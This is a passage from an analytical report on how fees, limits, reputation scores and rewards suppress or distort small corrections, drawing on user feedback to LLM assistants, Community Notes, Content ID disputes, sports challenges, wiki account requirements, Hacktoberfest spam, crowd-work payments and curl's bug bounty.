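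When people press thumbs-down, they are often reacting to faults they can see without checking anything. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from conversations that users of a large Chinese assistant had marked as unsatisfactory. In 63.8 percent of the 1,000 cases, the main fault was an answer that was too long, missed the user's intention or left the task unfinished. Factual errors accounted for 6.8 percent. Hong and colleagues filtered the conversations and balanced them across types of task, so these figures aren't the raw rates of complaint. The low share of factual errors could mean that the assistant made few of them, that users didn't notice them, or that users didn't think them worth reporting.

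The unreported corrections could have been useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took objections that users had typed in real conversations and asked two language models to revise the disputed answers, once with the objection and once without it. The objection raised the share of faults fixed from 70 to 89 percent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for the smaller one. Another model judged whether each fault was fixed, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's on these conversations. The results were clearer for errors the researchers planted themselves. The larger model fixed 96 percent of these with a correction and 86 percent without one, and the smaller model fixed 78 percent with a correction and 43 percent without one.

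A small correction that reaches the developer can still be lost if the developer relies on an AI judge to decide which feedback is worth keeping. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the real conversations in which only the revision informed by the user had fixed the fault. When they asked a strong model which revision was better, it chose the corrected one in 34 percent of cases for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller.

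### When the right to report depends on agreeing

On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can attach a note to a post that they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X displays the notes that do well. The system, called Community Notes, tries to avoid rewarding notes that only one side likes. As Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, describe it, the algorithm explains each rating as

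rating = μ + h + i + f·g.

Here μ is the overall average, *h* is how generous the rater usually is, and *i* is how helpful the note is to people in general. The numbers *f* and *g* place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from past ratings. If the rater and the note are on the same side, f·g is positive, and the algorithm attributes some of the rater's approval to their shared viewpoint instead of to *i*. In the version that Alimohammadi and colleagues examined, X displays a note if *i* is at least 0.4.

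In September 2022, X added two scores that determine what volunteers may do. Rating Impact rises when a volunteer's rating agrees with a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. Newcomers must reach a minimum score before they can write notes, whereas some wikis require only an account to edit. Writing Impact covers the notes people write themselves, and writers can't submit more if at least three of their latest five are rated not helpful.

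Under these scores, people can expect to lose points for a report that others are likely to disagree with, even if it is right. Suppose a rating earns one point if it matches the note's final status and loses one if it doesn't. A volunteer who thinks a note is helpful, but sees only a 30 percent chance that it will end up with that status, would lose an average of 0.4 points by rating it helpful.

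| What the volunteer does | Expected change in score |
|---|---|
| Rates the note helpful, as they believe | −0.4 |
| Says nothing | 0 |
| Rates the note not helpful | +0.4 |

The score gives this volunteer a reason to report the opposite of what they think, whereas a flat fee would give them a reason to stay silent. A false rating is worse for X than a missing one because it counts against the note.

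Alimohammadi and colleagues model a milder version of this behaviour, in which people shift their ratings towards the result they expect:

reported rating = ρ × own view + (1 − ρ) × expected result.

The weight ρ that volunteers give their own view is 1 if they report honestly. If a volunteer's own view is 0.9 and the expected result is 0.2, a ρ of 0.6 leads the volunteer to report 0.62. The model assumes that ρ is lower on controversial subjects. With a ρ of 0.3, the same volunteer would report 0.41.

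The researchers used X's public record of notes and ratings from June 2022 to May 2023 to see whether people behaved this way. They ran the published algorithm on the data week by week and compared the periods before and after October 1, 2022. Raters on the less common side of the viewpoint scale, whom they call the minority, made up 41.6 percent of raters before that date and 36.2 percent afterwards.

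| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Minority raters' average distance from the centre of the scale | 0.522 | 0.413 |
| Correlation between shared viewpoint and rating, among 1,202 established raters | 0.792 | 0.525 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note became "helpful" | 6.2% | 19.9% |

The first two rows are consistent with minority raters moving towards the majority. New arrivals alone probably don't explain this, because the second row covers people who were active both before and after the change. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters'. Notes on controversial topics became more successful, but notes on other topics improved much more. The gap between them widened by about 9 points from the 12 weeks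 before the change to the 12 weeks after (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 16).

The comparison has no control group, such as a similar platform that didn't adopt the scores. X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time, which is probably why both kinds of note did better. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, and the United States held elections in November, so the mix of posts and people may have changed for other reasons. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison between topics descriptive and acknowledge that it doesn't identify the cause. There is also no independent record of which notes deserved to succeed. Some minority raters may have changed their ratings because they had learned what makes a good note.

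The researchers sorted notes by topic and viewpoint, not by the size of the error, so their results bear only indirectly on small corrections. Supporting an uncontroversial correction is fairly safe, however small it is, but writing one may be riskier. If raters think a note about a wrong date is accurate but unnecessary, they may rate it not helpful, and a writer with three such notes out of five would lose the right to submit more.

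Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters who are more consistent, after allowing for their generosity and viewpoint. A volunteer who regularly disagrees with the majority would keep their influence as long as the disagreement was predictable. In a test on data from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28 percent and the average error by 6 percent. But predictable raters aren't necessarily right, and the test measured only how well the method predicted ratings.

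### Penalties for unfounded notices

A platform can instead penalise only reports that are plainly baseless. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to let people report content they believe is illegal. If someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, Article 23 requires the platform to suspend the processing of their notices for a reasonable period, after first warning them. According to the law's preamble, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that it is unfounded without any substantive analysis.

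The platform must judge each case separately, considering how many unfounded notices the person sent in a given period, what share of their notices were unfounded, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended. Someone who sent four unfounded notices out of 200 is therefore in a better position than someone who sent four out of five.

This rule keeps the reporter's loss from a rejected report, *L*, close to zero if they only make occasional honest mistakes. Under Rating Impact, by contrast, every disagreement lowers the volunteer's score. Article 23 could still deter careful people who don't know how a platform will judge a borderline notice, especially if they report often and would lose a lot by being suspended.

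Effort is probably the greater obstacle to small reports. Under Article 16 of the same law, a notice should explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, and it should usually include the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. This takes as long for a trivial violation as for a serious one. Many small errors, such as a wrong date, aren't illegal, so the procedure doesn't cover them.

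### What a high success rate says about missing disputes

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploaded videos with recordings that copyright owners have supplied. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or track its audience. An uploader who thinks the claim is wrong can dispute it. The dispute is a correction as this report uses the term, and it goes first to the owner who made the claim.

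YouTube recorded about 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021, according to its first copyright transparency report. Uploaders disputed roughly 3.7 million of them, or 0.5 percent, and won about 60 percent of those disputes. Since most disputes succeeded, other uploaders probably could have won too but never tried.

If disputing took no effort and losing had no consequences, an uploader with a 10 percent chance of winning might as well try, and many such disputes would lower the average success rate. A success rate of 60 percent suggests that people with weaker cases mostly don't dispute, and some of those cases would have won. Disputing takes time, and if an uploader continues to contest a claim, the copyright owner can file a formal takedown request. A valid request puts a copyright strike on the uploader's channel, and YouTube can close a channel that collects three. Few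 people would accept even a slight risk of a strike over a video that earns $2.

But the same two percentages can arise when no correct disputes are missing. These invented cases each begin with 1,000 claims.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 3 | 53 |
| Wrong claims that uploaders dispute | 3 | 3 |
| Valid claims that uploaders dispute | 2 | 2 |
| Share of claims disputed | 0.5% | 0.5% |
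| Share of disputes won | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong claims that nobody disputes | 0 | 50 |

The published percentages cover only disputed claims, so they can't distinguish these cases. An auditor could do so by checking a random sample of undisputed claims. YouTube could also make disputing easier for a randomly chosen group of uploaders and see how often the additional disputes succeeded. If nearly all of them failed, few correct disputes had been missing.

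Winning a dispute doesn't prove that the claim was wrong. A claim lapses if its owner doesn't respond within 30 days, and an owner might let a valid one lapse because defending it isn't worth the trouble. A loss can be equally misleading, because the party that made the claim decides the dispute first.

### Challenges in limited supply

Sport offers a rare chance to count the corrections that nobody made. When a baseball batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire decides whether it passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. For the 2026 season, Major League Baseball introduced a system that lets players challenge these calls. Each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge, and they have to do so immediately, without help from the bench. Cameras measure every pitch, so a computer can settle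 a challenge within seconds.

Suppose a player thinks the umpire is wrong with probability *p*, overturning the call is worth *v* to the team, and an unused challenge is worth *W* because the team may need it later. A challenge makes sense if

p·v > (1 − p)·W,

or, equivalently, if *p* is greater than W/(v + W). If *v* and *W* are in runs and *W* is 0.1, a minor call worth 0.05 runs needs a 67 percent chance of success. A call worth 0.4 runs with the bases full needs only 20 percent.

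If the player is certain, *p* is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so every wrong call is worth challenging, however small, because the team gets the challenge back. Unlike a flat fee or Apple's cap on open bug reports, this rule takes nothing from someone who is certain and right. But a player has about two seconds to judge a fast pitch that missed by a centimetre, so players must rarely be certain. In practice, the limit mainly suppresses challenges to minor calls that players think are probably wrong. The effect is stronger once a team has only one challenge left, because losing it would leave the team unable to contest anything.

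The league tried the system in 288 spring training games in 2025. Teams won 617 of their 1,182 challenges, so their reports had a precision of 52 percent. They corrected about two calls per game, but calculating recall also requires the total number of wrong calls. If umpires made an average of ten mistakes per game, for example, the players corrected 21 percent of them. With Content ID, somebody would have to investigate each undisputed claim to find the missing corrections. In baseball, an analyst can compare the umpire's calls with the measurements and sort the unchallenged mistakes by inning, score and distance from the strike zone. This would reveal whether players ignored small mistakes to save a challenge or didn't notice them.

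Professional tennis used a similar rule for years. Players had a small number of challenges per set, which they could use to request an electronic review of a line call, and they lost a challenge only if the call had been right. *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis* (Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues, 2012) compared players' decisions with a model that weighs the current point against the value of saving the challenge. Players challenged more readily when the point mattered more and when they had less reason to save a challenge. Their decisions were close to the best strategy in the model.

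Professional players who know the rules well therefore seem to ration their challenges sensibly, deliberately letting some minor errors stand. This is good for the player, but not necessarily for the accuracy of the calls. The limit on challenges exists to avoid delays, so it becomes less useful as checking gets faster. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calls on every shot, so players there no longer have to decide which mistakes are worth a challenge.

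## What have wikis and paid crowd work shown about raising the bar?

A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Some wikis have suddenly made editing take more effort, so researchers can compare the edits people made just before the change with those they made just after. For example, when a wiki starts requiring an account, a reader who could have added a missing comma in a few seconds has to register and log in first.

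### When 136 wikis began to require accounts

Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis on Wikia (now Fandom), which hosts sites on subjects such as video games, television series and food. Each wiki's administrators had requested or agreed to a setting that blocked anyone without an account from editing. The block took effect at once, and Hill and Shaw found no advance announcements when they searched a random tenth of the wikis. They compared the eight weeks before the block with the eight weeks after, and estimated the jump when the block began after allowing for each wiki's own trend.

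They counted an edit as low quality if a different user later returned the page to exactly its earlier state. As a stricter measure of good work, they counted how many of the page's next seven versions still contained the words in each edit.

| Weekly total on a typical wiki | Before | After | Fall (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that somebody later undid | 44 | 10 | 77% (69–83%) |
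| Edits that nobody undid | 617 | 409 | 34% (21–45%) |
| Surviving words, counted once per version | 126,000 | 70,200 | 44% (30–56%) |

The block reduced edits on the typical wiki by 242 a week, and other users would have undone only 34 of those. The wiki lost about six lasting edits for every bad one it avoided. Administrators watching for vandalism would still have thought the block a success, because bad edits fell by more than three quarters, although they had made up only about 7 percent of the total. Hill and Shaw point out that undoing damage usually takes less work than writing something useful, and they advise most communities to let people edit without accounts.

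People who already had accounts also edited less, although the block placed no new requirement on them. Their lasting edits fell by about 37 percent and their surviving words by about 38 percent. Hill and Shaw's explanation is that edits by passing readers, even poor ones, prompt regular editors to return and improve the page. Regular editors also had less vandalism to undo, and each undo counts as an edit, but 34 fewer bad edits a week can explain at most about 34 of the 208 lasting edits that disappeared. A reader who fixes a comma may therefore also improve the page indirectly, if a regular editor notices the change and rewrites the paragraph.

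The number of surviving words fell more than the number of edits, though the two confidence intervals overlap, so the figures don't show that the block stopped mainly tiny fixes. If it had, surviving words would have fallen less than edits, because a one-word correction adds at most seven to the count of surviving words, while a new 300-word passage can add 2,100. One possible reason is that people create an account only once. Someone who plans 500 edits hardly notices the effort, while for someone who expects to make only one, that edit has to justify all of the effort, whatever its size. Hill and Shaw also cite a 2016 study of a citizen-science website, where volunteers classified over 60 percent more items when they didn't need accounts.

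These findings call for caution, partly because the administrators chose when to impose the block. If they did so during a wave of vandalism, some of the vandalism might have subsided without it. Hill and Shaw had no comparable wikis without a block and don't claim that their estimates apply elsewhere. Lasting edits fell on 86 wikis but rose on 50. The number of new editors rose by 22 percent on average, but a few large wikis accounted for much of the increase, and the number fell on more wikis than it rose on. An edit that nobody undid may also be wrong if nobody checked it.

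### Why Portuguese Wikipedia seemed to lose less

Portuguese Wikipedia's editors voted to require accounts to edit from October 4, 2020. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact report for Login Required Experiment on Portuguese Wikipedia* compares the following nine months with the same months a year earlier and finds no significant harm. A year later, Persian Wikipedia tried requiring accounts only for editing articles. *Measure impact of requiring login to edit articles on Persian Wikipedia*, a page on the Foundation's task tracker, Phabricator, compares a week just before that change with a week about two months later.

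| | Fandom wikis | Portuguese Wikipedia | Persian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that somebody undid | −77% | −44% to −47% | −45% |
| Lasting edits | −34% | −1% to +6% | −19% |
| New accounts or new editors | +22%, but uncertain | +20% and +26%, then no change | no change |

Portuguese Wikipedia may have lost edits in a way these figures don't show. The Foundation notes that the monthly average for all Wikipedias rose by 13.5 percent in the first of the three quarters, and Wikimedia Phabricator's *Estimate the number of edits on Portuguese Wikipedia if not turning* (2021) records growth in other European and South American languages that didn't occur in Portuguese. If Portuguese Wikipedia had grown at the average rate, it would have had about 204,000 lasting edits a month instead of 178,000, so the account requirement could have reduced lasting edits by 13 percent. This comparison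 is crude, because the languages may have grown at different rates for other reasons. The Foundation forecast what would have happened without the requirement and found no statistical evidence of harm.

The Persian results look more like those from Fandom. Lasting edits fell by about 6,700 a week and undone edits by about 2,500, so the wiki lost between two and three lasting edits for each undone edit it avoided. Comparing two single weeks gives only weak evidence, since ordinary fluctuations could produce part of the difference. In a Wikimedia Phabricator discussion, Romanian editors considering the same step noted that the Persian trial didn't seem to confirm the Portuguese result.

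Differences in design may explain some of the gap. A Portuguese editor wrote that their wiki had redirected the edit button to the log-in page, where a banner explained why people needed an account. Persian Wikipedia showed a message that suggested requesting the change on the article's discussion page. Edits to those pages by people without accounts did not clearly increase, so few people seem to have taken the suggestion. One participant concluded that these readers "just gave up on editing altogether". If so, the number of corrections a wiki loses depends on what people see after they click "edit" as well as on the rule requiring an account.

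Bayer, in *IP editors, inclusiveness and empathy, cyclones, and world heritage*, suggests another reason, which is that only people with accounts could use the features the Foundation had built to help newcomers. A reader who registered on Portuguese Wikipedia therefore got more help than one who didn't. Bayer also points out that the Foundation used simpler statistics than Hill and Shaw, who looked for a sudden jump in weekly data. The Foundation's year-on-year comparison can miss a loss if something else raised editing over the same year.

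An account requirement can also let a wiki relax other barriers. When vandals keep attacking an article, administrators protect it, so many people can't edit it. In the first quarter of the Portuguese change, the number of protected pages fell from 825 to 185, so newcomers who registered could correct articles that had been closed to them. In a survey of 19 Portuguese editors, 14 supported the requirement, and one said they now had more time to help beginners. But the survey covered only people who had stayed, and readers who had left because of the log-in page would have judged the change differently.

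The value of such a barrier also depends on how many edits the community can triage. According to another Wikimedia Phabricator page, Persian Wikipedia adopted its restriction because volunteers fighting vandalism could no longer keep up. The restriction ended in April 2022, after six months, because extending it would have required the editors' agreement.

### A minimum size for edits

Creating an account takes the same effort whether a reader wants to add a comma or a chapter. Stack Exchange's six-character minimum, by contrast, blocks only small edits. Abel (2011), in *Change this behavior to allow for spelling corrections and the like*, asked the company to let spelling corrections through. Another user, Shog9, defended the limit as a way to save reviewers' time and to discourage incomplete edits, in which someone fixes one misspelling and leaves the rest. The error message prompts editors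 to look for something else to improve in the post.

Suppose two reviewers each spend 30 seconds on an edit that fixes a misspelling, and the misspelling slows each reader by one second. The correction saves as much time as the review took only after 60 people have read the post. If only ten people will ever open the question, the limit saves reviewers more time than readers lose.

Other short corrections make up for that minute of reviewers' time much sooner. One answer about a database command had `.` where the command needed `*.*`. Adding the two asterisks could save at least that much time as soon as one reader copied the command.

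Shog9 doubted that many posts are perfect apart from five characters and asked for evidence. Complaints alone can't settle the question, but Stack Exchange's records might. The limit doesn't apply to experienced users, so the company could count how often they change only a few characters in a post. The count would still miss errors in posts that these users seldom read.

Users padded their edits to reach the six-character minimum by adding spaces, or recommended using invisible characters and hidden comments. Padding doesn't save reviewers any work, because they still have to check the same small correction. It also leaves clutter in the text and favours people who know the tricks over people who have found a serious error. One user who wanted to make a question easier to read gave up because of the minimum.

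Stack Exchange also relaxed its treatment of small edits by removing "too minor" as a reason for reviewers to reject them. Stack Overflow's *New Editing Badges and Enhancements to Suggested Edits* (2014) explains that the company did this so that reviewers would approve helpful edits more consistently, "even small ones". Reviewers could still reject an edit that changed a detail and overlooked large flaws. The change made approval more likely for a six-character correction, but the minimum edit length remained, so a two-character correction still never reached a reviewer.

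### A T-shirt for four changes

In October 2020, open-source projects had the opposite problem, because a reward gave people a reason to submit worthless changes. Every October, the cloud computing company DigitalOcean runs Hacktoberfest, an event that encourages contributions to open-source software. According to DigitalOcean's *Announcing Hacktoberfest 2020* (2020), participants who completed four valid pull requests could choose a T-shirt or have a tree planted. The company planned to ship 70,000 shirts.

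The gain *v(s)* was therefore a quarter of a shirt for an error of any size, whether the change fixed a crash or moved a comma. Someone who mainly wanted the shirt would look for the four easiest changes.

Phoebe Quincy, who leads the event, describes the result in *Overcoming spam during Hacktoberfest*. A YouTube video taught thousands of people how to make meaningless changes. Many added a useless comment to a line of code, and others proposed incorrect punctuation in the documentation. Some created fake projects and approved changes that their friends submitted. A maintainer quoted in InfoQ's *Hacked Off Hacktoberfest* (2020) had helped close 11 spam pull requests on a single project in a day. Each pull request notified the 485 people following the project, for a total of more than 5,000 notifications.

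A maintainer can't tell a right comma from a wrong one without reading the sentence. The flood therefore also lowered the chance of acceptance, *p*, for people with real punctuation fixes, since a busy maintainer would probably be suspicious of any tiny change.

Under rules DigitalOcean introduced on October 3, a change earned credit only if a maintainer accepted it. The maintainer could do this by marking the change as accepted or, if the project had joined the event by adding a "hacktoberfest" label to its page, by merging or approving it. In 2021, the company began banning people who submitted several spam changes.

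Quincy reports that maintainers received better contributions in 2021, although fewer people took part. Participants made 294,451 accepted pull requests that year. This is the organiser's own account, and it gives no count of accepted pull requests for 2020, so readers can't calculate how many useful contributions the new rules prevented.

The opt-in rule removed a reward without blocking any corrections. Someone who found a misspelling in a project outside the event could still send the fix but wouldn't earn credit towards a shirt. Maintainers who refused every typo-only change would turn that person away along with the shirt collectors. GitHub also lets maintainers temporarily block new users, but those users then can't report bugs or comment either.

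### Paying workers to admit doubt

Hacktoberfest's organisers had to attract volunteers, while companies that collect labels for AI training often pay people per answer. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a worker might earn a few cents for saying whether a photograph shows the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who isn't sure can guess and still earn money if the guess is right.

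Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment that makes guessing unprofitable. Workers can answer "I'm not sure" to any question. The requester hides a few test questions with known answers among the rest, and only these determine the bonus. The bonus starts small, and each right answer multiplies it by 1/*T*, where *T* is a number between 0 and 1 that the requester chooses. Answering "I'm not sure" leaves the bonus unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to zero.

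For example, with *T* = 0.5 and three test questions, the bonus might start at 10 cents and double with each right answer, up to 80 cents.

To see when a worker should skip, let *M* be the bonus they expect from the other questions, and let *p* be the chance that their answer to this one is right. If it is a test question, skipping leaves them with *M*. Answering gives them *M*/*T* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so the expected bonus is p·M/T. Answering is better if

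p·M/T > M, or p > T.

If it isn't a test question, the answer makes no difference to the bonus. The worker should therefore answer when they are more than *T* confident and skip when they are less. The amount *M* cancels out, so the same cut-off applies to every question.

Wiping out the whole bonus for one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou proved that no other payment meets two modest conditions. It must make *T* the best cut-off for the worker, and it must pay no bonus to someone whose every attempted test answer is wrong. The first condition means that a worker who is exactly *T* confident must expect the same from answering as from skipping:

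T·(pay if right) + (1 − T)·(pay if wrong) = pay if skipped.

Suppose there are two test questions and the worker gets the first one wrong. If they skip the second, their only attempt was wrong, so they receive nothing and the right-hand side is zero. Neither payment on the left can be negative, so both must also be zero. The worker therefore gets no bonus even if they answer the second question correctly.

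The harshness keeps spam unprofitable. In the 80-cent example, someone who guesses at three yes-or-no test questions gets them all right one time in eight, and so earns 10 cents on average. If the requester instead paid for each question separately, with half as much for a skip as for a right answer, the guesser would average 40 cents.

Unlike a fee, this payment doesn't silence people who are certain, however trivial the question. It may silence people who are only fairly sure, and not always at the intended level of confidence. If a worker knew they had built up 40 cents and had one test question left, an answer they were 60 percent sure of would earn them 48 cents on average. A cautious worker might still skip the question and keep the 40 cents. Shah and Zhou expect this to matter little for people who do many small tasks a day, because their earnings average out. They also extend the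 method to workers who dislike risk.

### What the experiments found

Shah and Zhou ran nine experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2013, with tasks such as identifying bridges, copying licence plates and naming breeds of dog. In each experiment, 35 workers received an ordinary payment per correct answer and could not skip questions, 35 received the double-or-nothing payment, and 35 could also state how sure they were. When workers could skip questions, they made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, and the total cost was similar or lower.

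Zhou's slides, also titled *Double or Nothing*, give figures for three of the tasks.

| Task | Answers of "I don't know" | Reduction in the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge | 20% | 75% |
| Naming the breed of a dog | 25% | 60% |
| Transcribing text | 25% | 50% |

These percentages can mean fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Suppose workers who must answer 100 questions get 80 right and 20 wrong. When allowed to skip, they pass over 25 questions and make 60 percent fewer errors per answer. Their error rate drops to 8 percent, so of their 75 answers, 6 are wrong and 69 are right. The requester avoids 14 wrong answers but loses 11 right ones. Precision rises from 80 to 92 percent, while the share of all questions answered correctly falls from 80 to 69 percent.

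A requester who asks several people each question can often tolerate this loss. Shah and Zhou took the five multiple-choice experiments, repeatedly drew groups of 3 to 11 workers, and chose each answer by majority vote. In most cases, the groups that could skip questions made fewer errors, and in many they made at most half as many. The workers who still answered were right often enough to make up for those who skipped.

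The experiments can't separate the effect of the payment from that of the skip button, because no group had the button with ordinary pay. Some workers may simply have welcomed an honest way to say they didn't know. Shah and Zhou call the results preliminary. They doubt that people fully understand a payment rule they have seen for only a few minutes, and they don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the outcome much.

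### When unsure workers know something

Skipping does more harm when all the workers know a little but none are confident. Suppose nine workers each have an independent 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If they all answer, the majority is right 73 percent of the time. With 101 such workers, it is right about 98 percent of the time. But if *T* is 0.75, they all skip, and the requester learns only that the question is hard.

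In Shah and Zhou's simulations, a cut-off of 0.75 reduced errors in all five populations they tried. Unlike the nine workers above, the workers in these populations varied in confidence, so some confident ones usually remained to answer. A requester would therefore want to know whether each question has its own experts before telling everyone else to stay silent.

Workers skip hard questions more often than easy ones, so a requester can send the questions with the most skips to an expert. A simple majority vote loses this information because it treats a skipped question as if the worker had never seen it.

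Shah and Zhou's other payment lets workers answer without claiming to be certain. For the dog breeds, each test question multiplied the bonus by these amounts:

| Worker's choice | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 2 | 0 |
| Moderate confidence | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Skip | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a worker is 40 percent sure that a dog is a Norfolk terrier. A random guess among ten breeds would be right only 10 percent of the time, so this worker knows a good deal. Under double or nothing with *T* = 0.5, answering would multiply the expected bonus by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the worker should skip. With the moderate option, the multiplier would be 0.4 × 1.66 + 0.6 × 0.67 = 1.07, so the worker should answer. By the same arithmetic, skipping is best only below about 33 percent confidence, and the highest level is best above about 66 percent. The requester then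 receives the less confident answers labeled as such and can give them less weight.

### Minimum approval ratings

Requesters can also exclude workers before they see a task. Mechanical Turk records the share of each worker's past work that requesters have approved, and a requester can set a minimum. Shah and Zhou admitted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 95 percent.

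This rule applied to all three groups, so the experiments don't show how much it improved the answers or how many capable people it kept out. But they suggest that a good record isn't enough. The option to skip, combined with the new bonus, could cut the error rate by half or more, so workers who had passed the minimum were still making many errors under ordinary pay.

A minimum rating also means that a rejection can shut a worker out of other tasks. A worker with 95 approvals out of 100 just meets a 95 percent minimum. One more rejection lowers their rating to 94.1 percent, and they need 19 approvals in a row to get back to 95 percent. Until then, they can't take any task with that minimum. A worker with 990 approvals out of 1,000 could have 42 more pieces of work rejected in a row and still meet it.

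The same mistake therefore hurts a newcomer far more than an established worker, as it can under Community Notes' writing limits or a bug bounty's track-record rule. A worker whose approval rating is close to the minimum has reason to avoid unfamiliar tasks, and to give the answer the requester probably expects even when the worker believes a different one is right. Approval ratings would then stay high while requesters received fewer corrections.

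## What happened when bug bounties raised the bar?

In 2025 and 2026, AI tools made security reports take almost no effort to write, and several bug bounty programs added barriers, cut rewards or closed in response. The curl project has one of the fullest records of such a change, because it publishes rejected reports as well as accepted ones. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and handles many of its security reports, puts the number of curl installations at about thirty billion in *The pressure*, in devices from phones to cars.

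### curl before and after the rewards

curl began paying for security flaws through HackerOne in April 2019. Over the life of the bounty, researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies finance.

After six years, Stenberg posted the totals under the name bagder. Of 520 reports, 78 (15 percent) identified a vulnerability and 104 (20 percent) identified a bug that wasn't a vulnerability. The team had labeled only 11 as "AI slop", worthless reports that people generated with a language model.

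The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities then fell sharply. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, put it at about 5 percent for the first half of 2025, when AI slop made up about 20 percent of reports. Three or four of the team's seven members worked on each report, and each of them spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it. If three people each spend an hour on every report, the team works 20 hours per real vulnerability at the old rate and 60 hours at the new one.

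HackerOne's reputation penalties worried only established researchers, because a newcomer could open another account the following week. Some people suggested an entry fee, but Stenberg preferred to end the rewards, because collecting fees across borders and handling payment disputes would create more work, and a fee would also stop some people who had found real flaws.

The rewards ended on January 31, 2026, and curl moved its private reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Far fewer reports arrived in February. But GitHub's system sent the full text of private reports by email and gave curl no way to publish the invalid ones, so curl returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards.

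By late April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share of real vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). The share of ordinary bugs had also risen, and it averaged about 43 percent from January through October 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

| Period | Rewards | Reports | Vulnerabilities | Real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities |
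|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six years | Yes | 1.7 a week | 15% | 20% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About 2 a week | About 5% | not given |
| Spring 2026 | No | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% | About 43% (2026 before November) |

In 2025, curl found about five vulnerabilities for every 100 reports it received. In spring 2026, reports came in twice as fast, and curl found about 15 vulnerabilities for every 100.

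### Rewards or better tools?

Several things changed at once, so the figures don't isolate the effect of ending the rewards. Before the change, a report with a 1% chance of being right earned $11.50 on average, and a report of a real flaw earned $1,150. Afterwards, both earned nothing, which on its own should have reduced real reports as well as junk. Junk did fall, but real reports rose about sixfold. Removing a payment doesn't make anyone better at finding flaws, so the other changes probably caused that rise.

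Better AI tools are a likelier cause of that rise, and they were already finding real problems while curl still paid. In a weekly email, *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*, Stenberg wrote that the team had finished checking 809 possible problems found with tools from the companies ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15 percent (some 120) were real, though most of these may have been ordinary bugs. By April 2026, nearly every security report showed signs of AI use. In an informal poll by Stenberg, people from more than two dozen other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend.

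Better tools don't explain everything, though. In May 2026, GitHub described a sharp increase in submissions that didn't demonstrate real security impact, and in October Google paused part of its open-source bounty because most automated submissions were invalid. Both companies were paying for reports, while curl, which had stopped paying, reported a much smaller junk problem that year. This is some evidence that rewards attract junk even when good tools are available.

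But rewards don't always lead to a surge in reports. HackerOne's figures for the four quarters before curl's bounty ended showed that reports to curl had risen sharply, while those to Ruby, Node.js and Rails, which also paid bounties, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Stenberg didn't know why curl had fared worse.

The moves between platforms further confuse the comparison. Reports slowed when curl ended its rewards and switched to GitHub, then increased after it returned to HackerOne, although curl still paid nothing. Stenberg had suspected that some senders hadn't worked out where to send their reports.

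None of these counts includes researchers who stopped examining curl because the reward had ended. Stenberg expected the best reporters to continue, and at least one serious flaw was reported without a reward. In October 2026, curl fixed its first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, which Stenberg (2026) had announced in advance in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Anthropic found and reported it, according to Stenberg's weekly email of November 14, 2026. A large AI company has little need for a $1,150 reward, so its report is weak evidence about what independent researchers do without one.

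### A month without reports

curl tried the highest possible barrier in July 2026, when it refused all vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could rest. In late May, reports had been arriving at more than one a day. If people had kept finding flaws at that rate and saved them up, about 30 would have been waiting when curl reopened in August.

Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of August 8, 2026, that only seven reports had arrived in the first week, one of which identified a real vulnerability. On August 14 he described the rate as still rather low. Some researchers may have looked at other software in July, in which case curl lost little except time. Others may have found a flaw, seen the notice and never come back. Stenberg was also on the security teams of other projects, where reports hadn't slowed.

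The lull had ended by October, when curl was receiving about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. Some of these could have been July's missing reports, but the count alone doesn't show how many of the findings were old.

### Real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities

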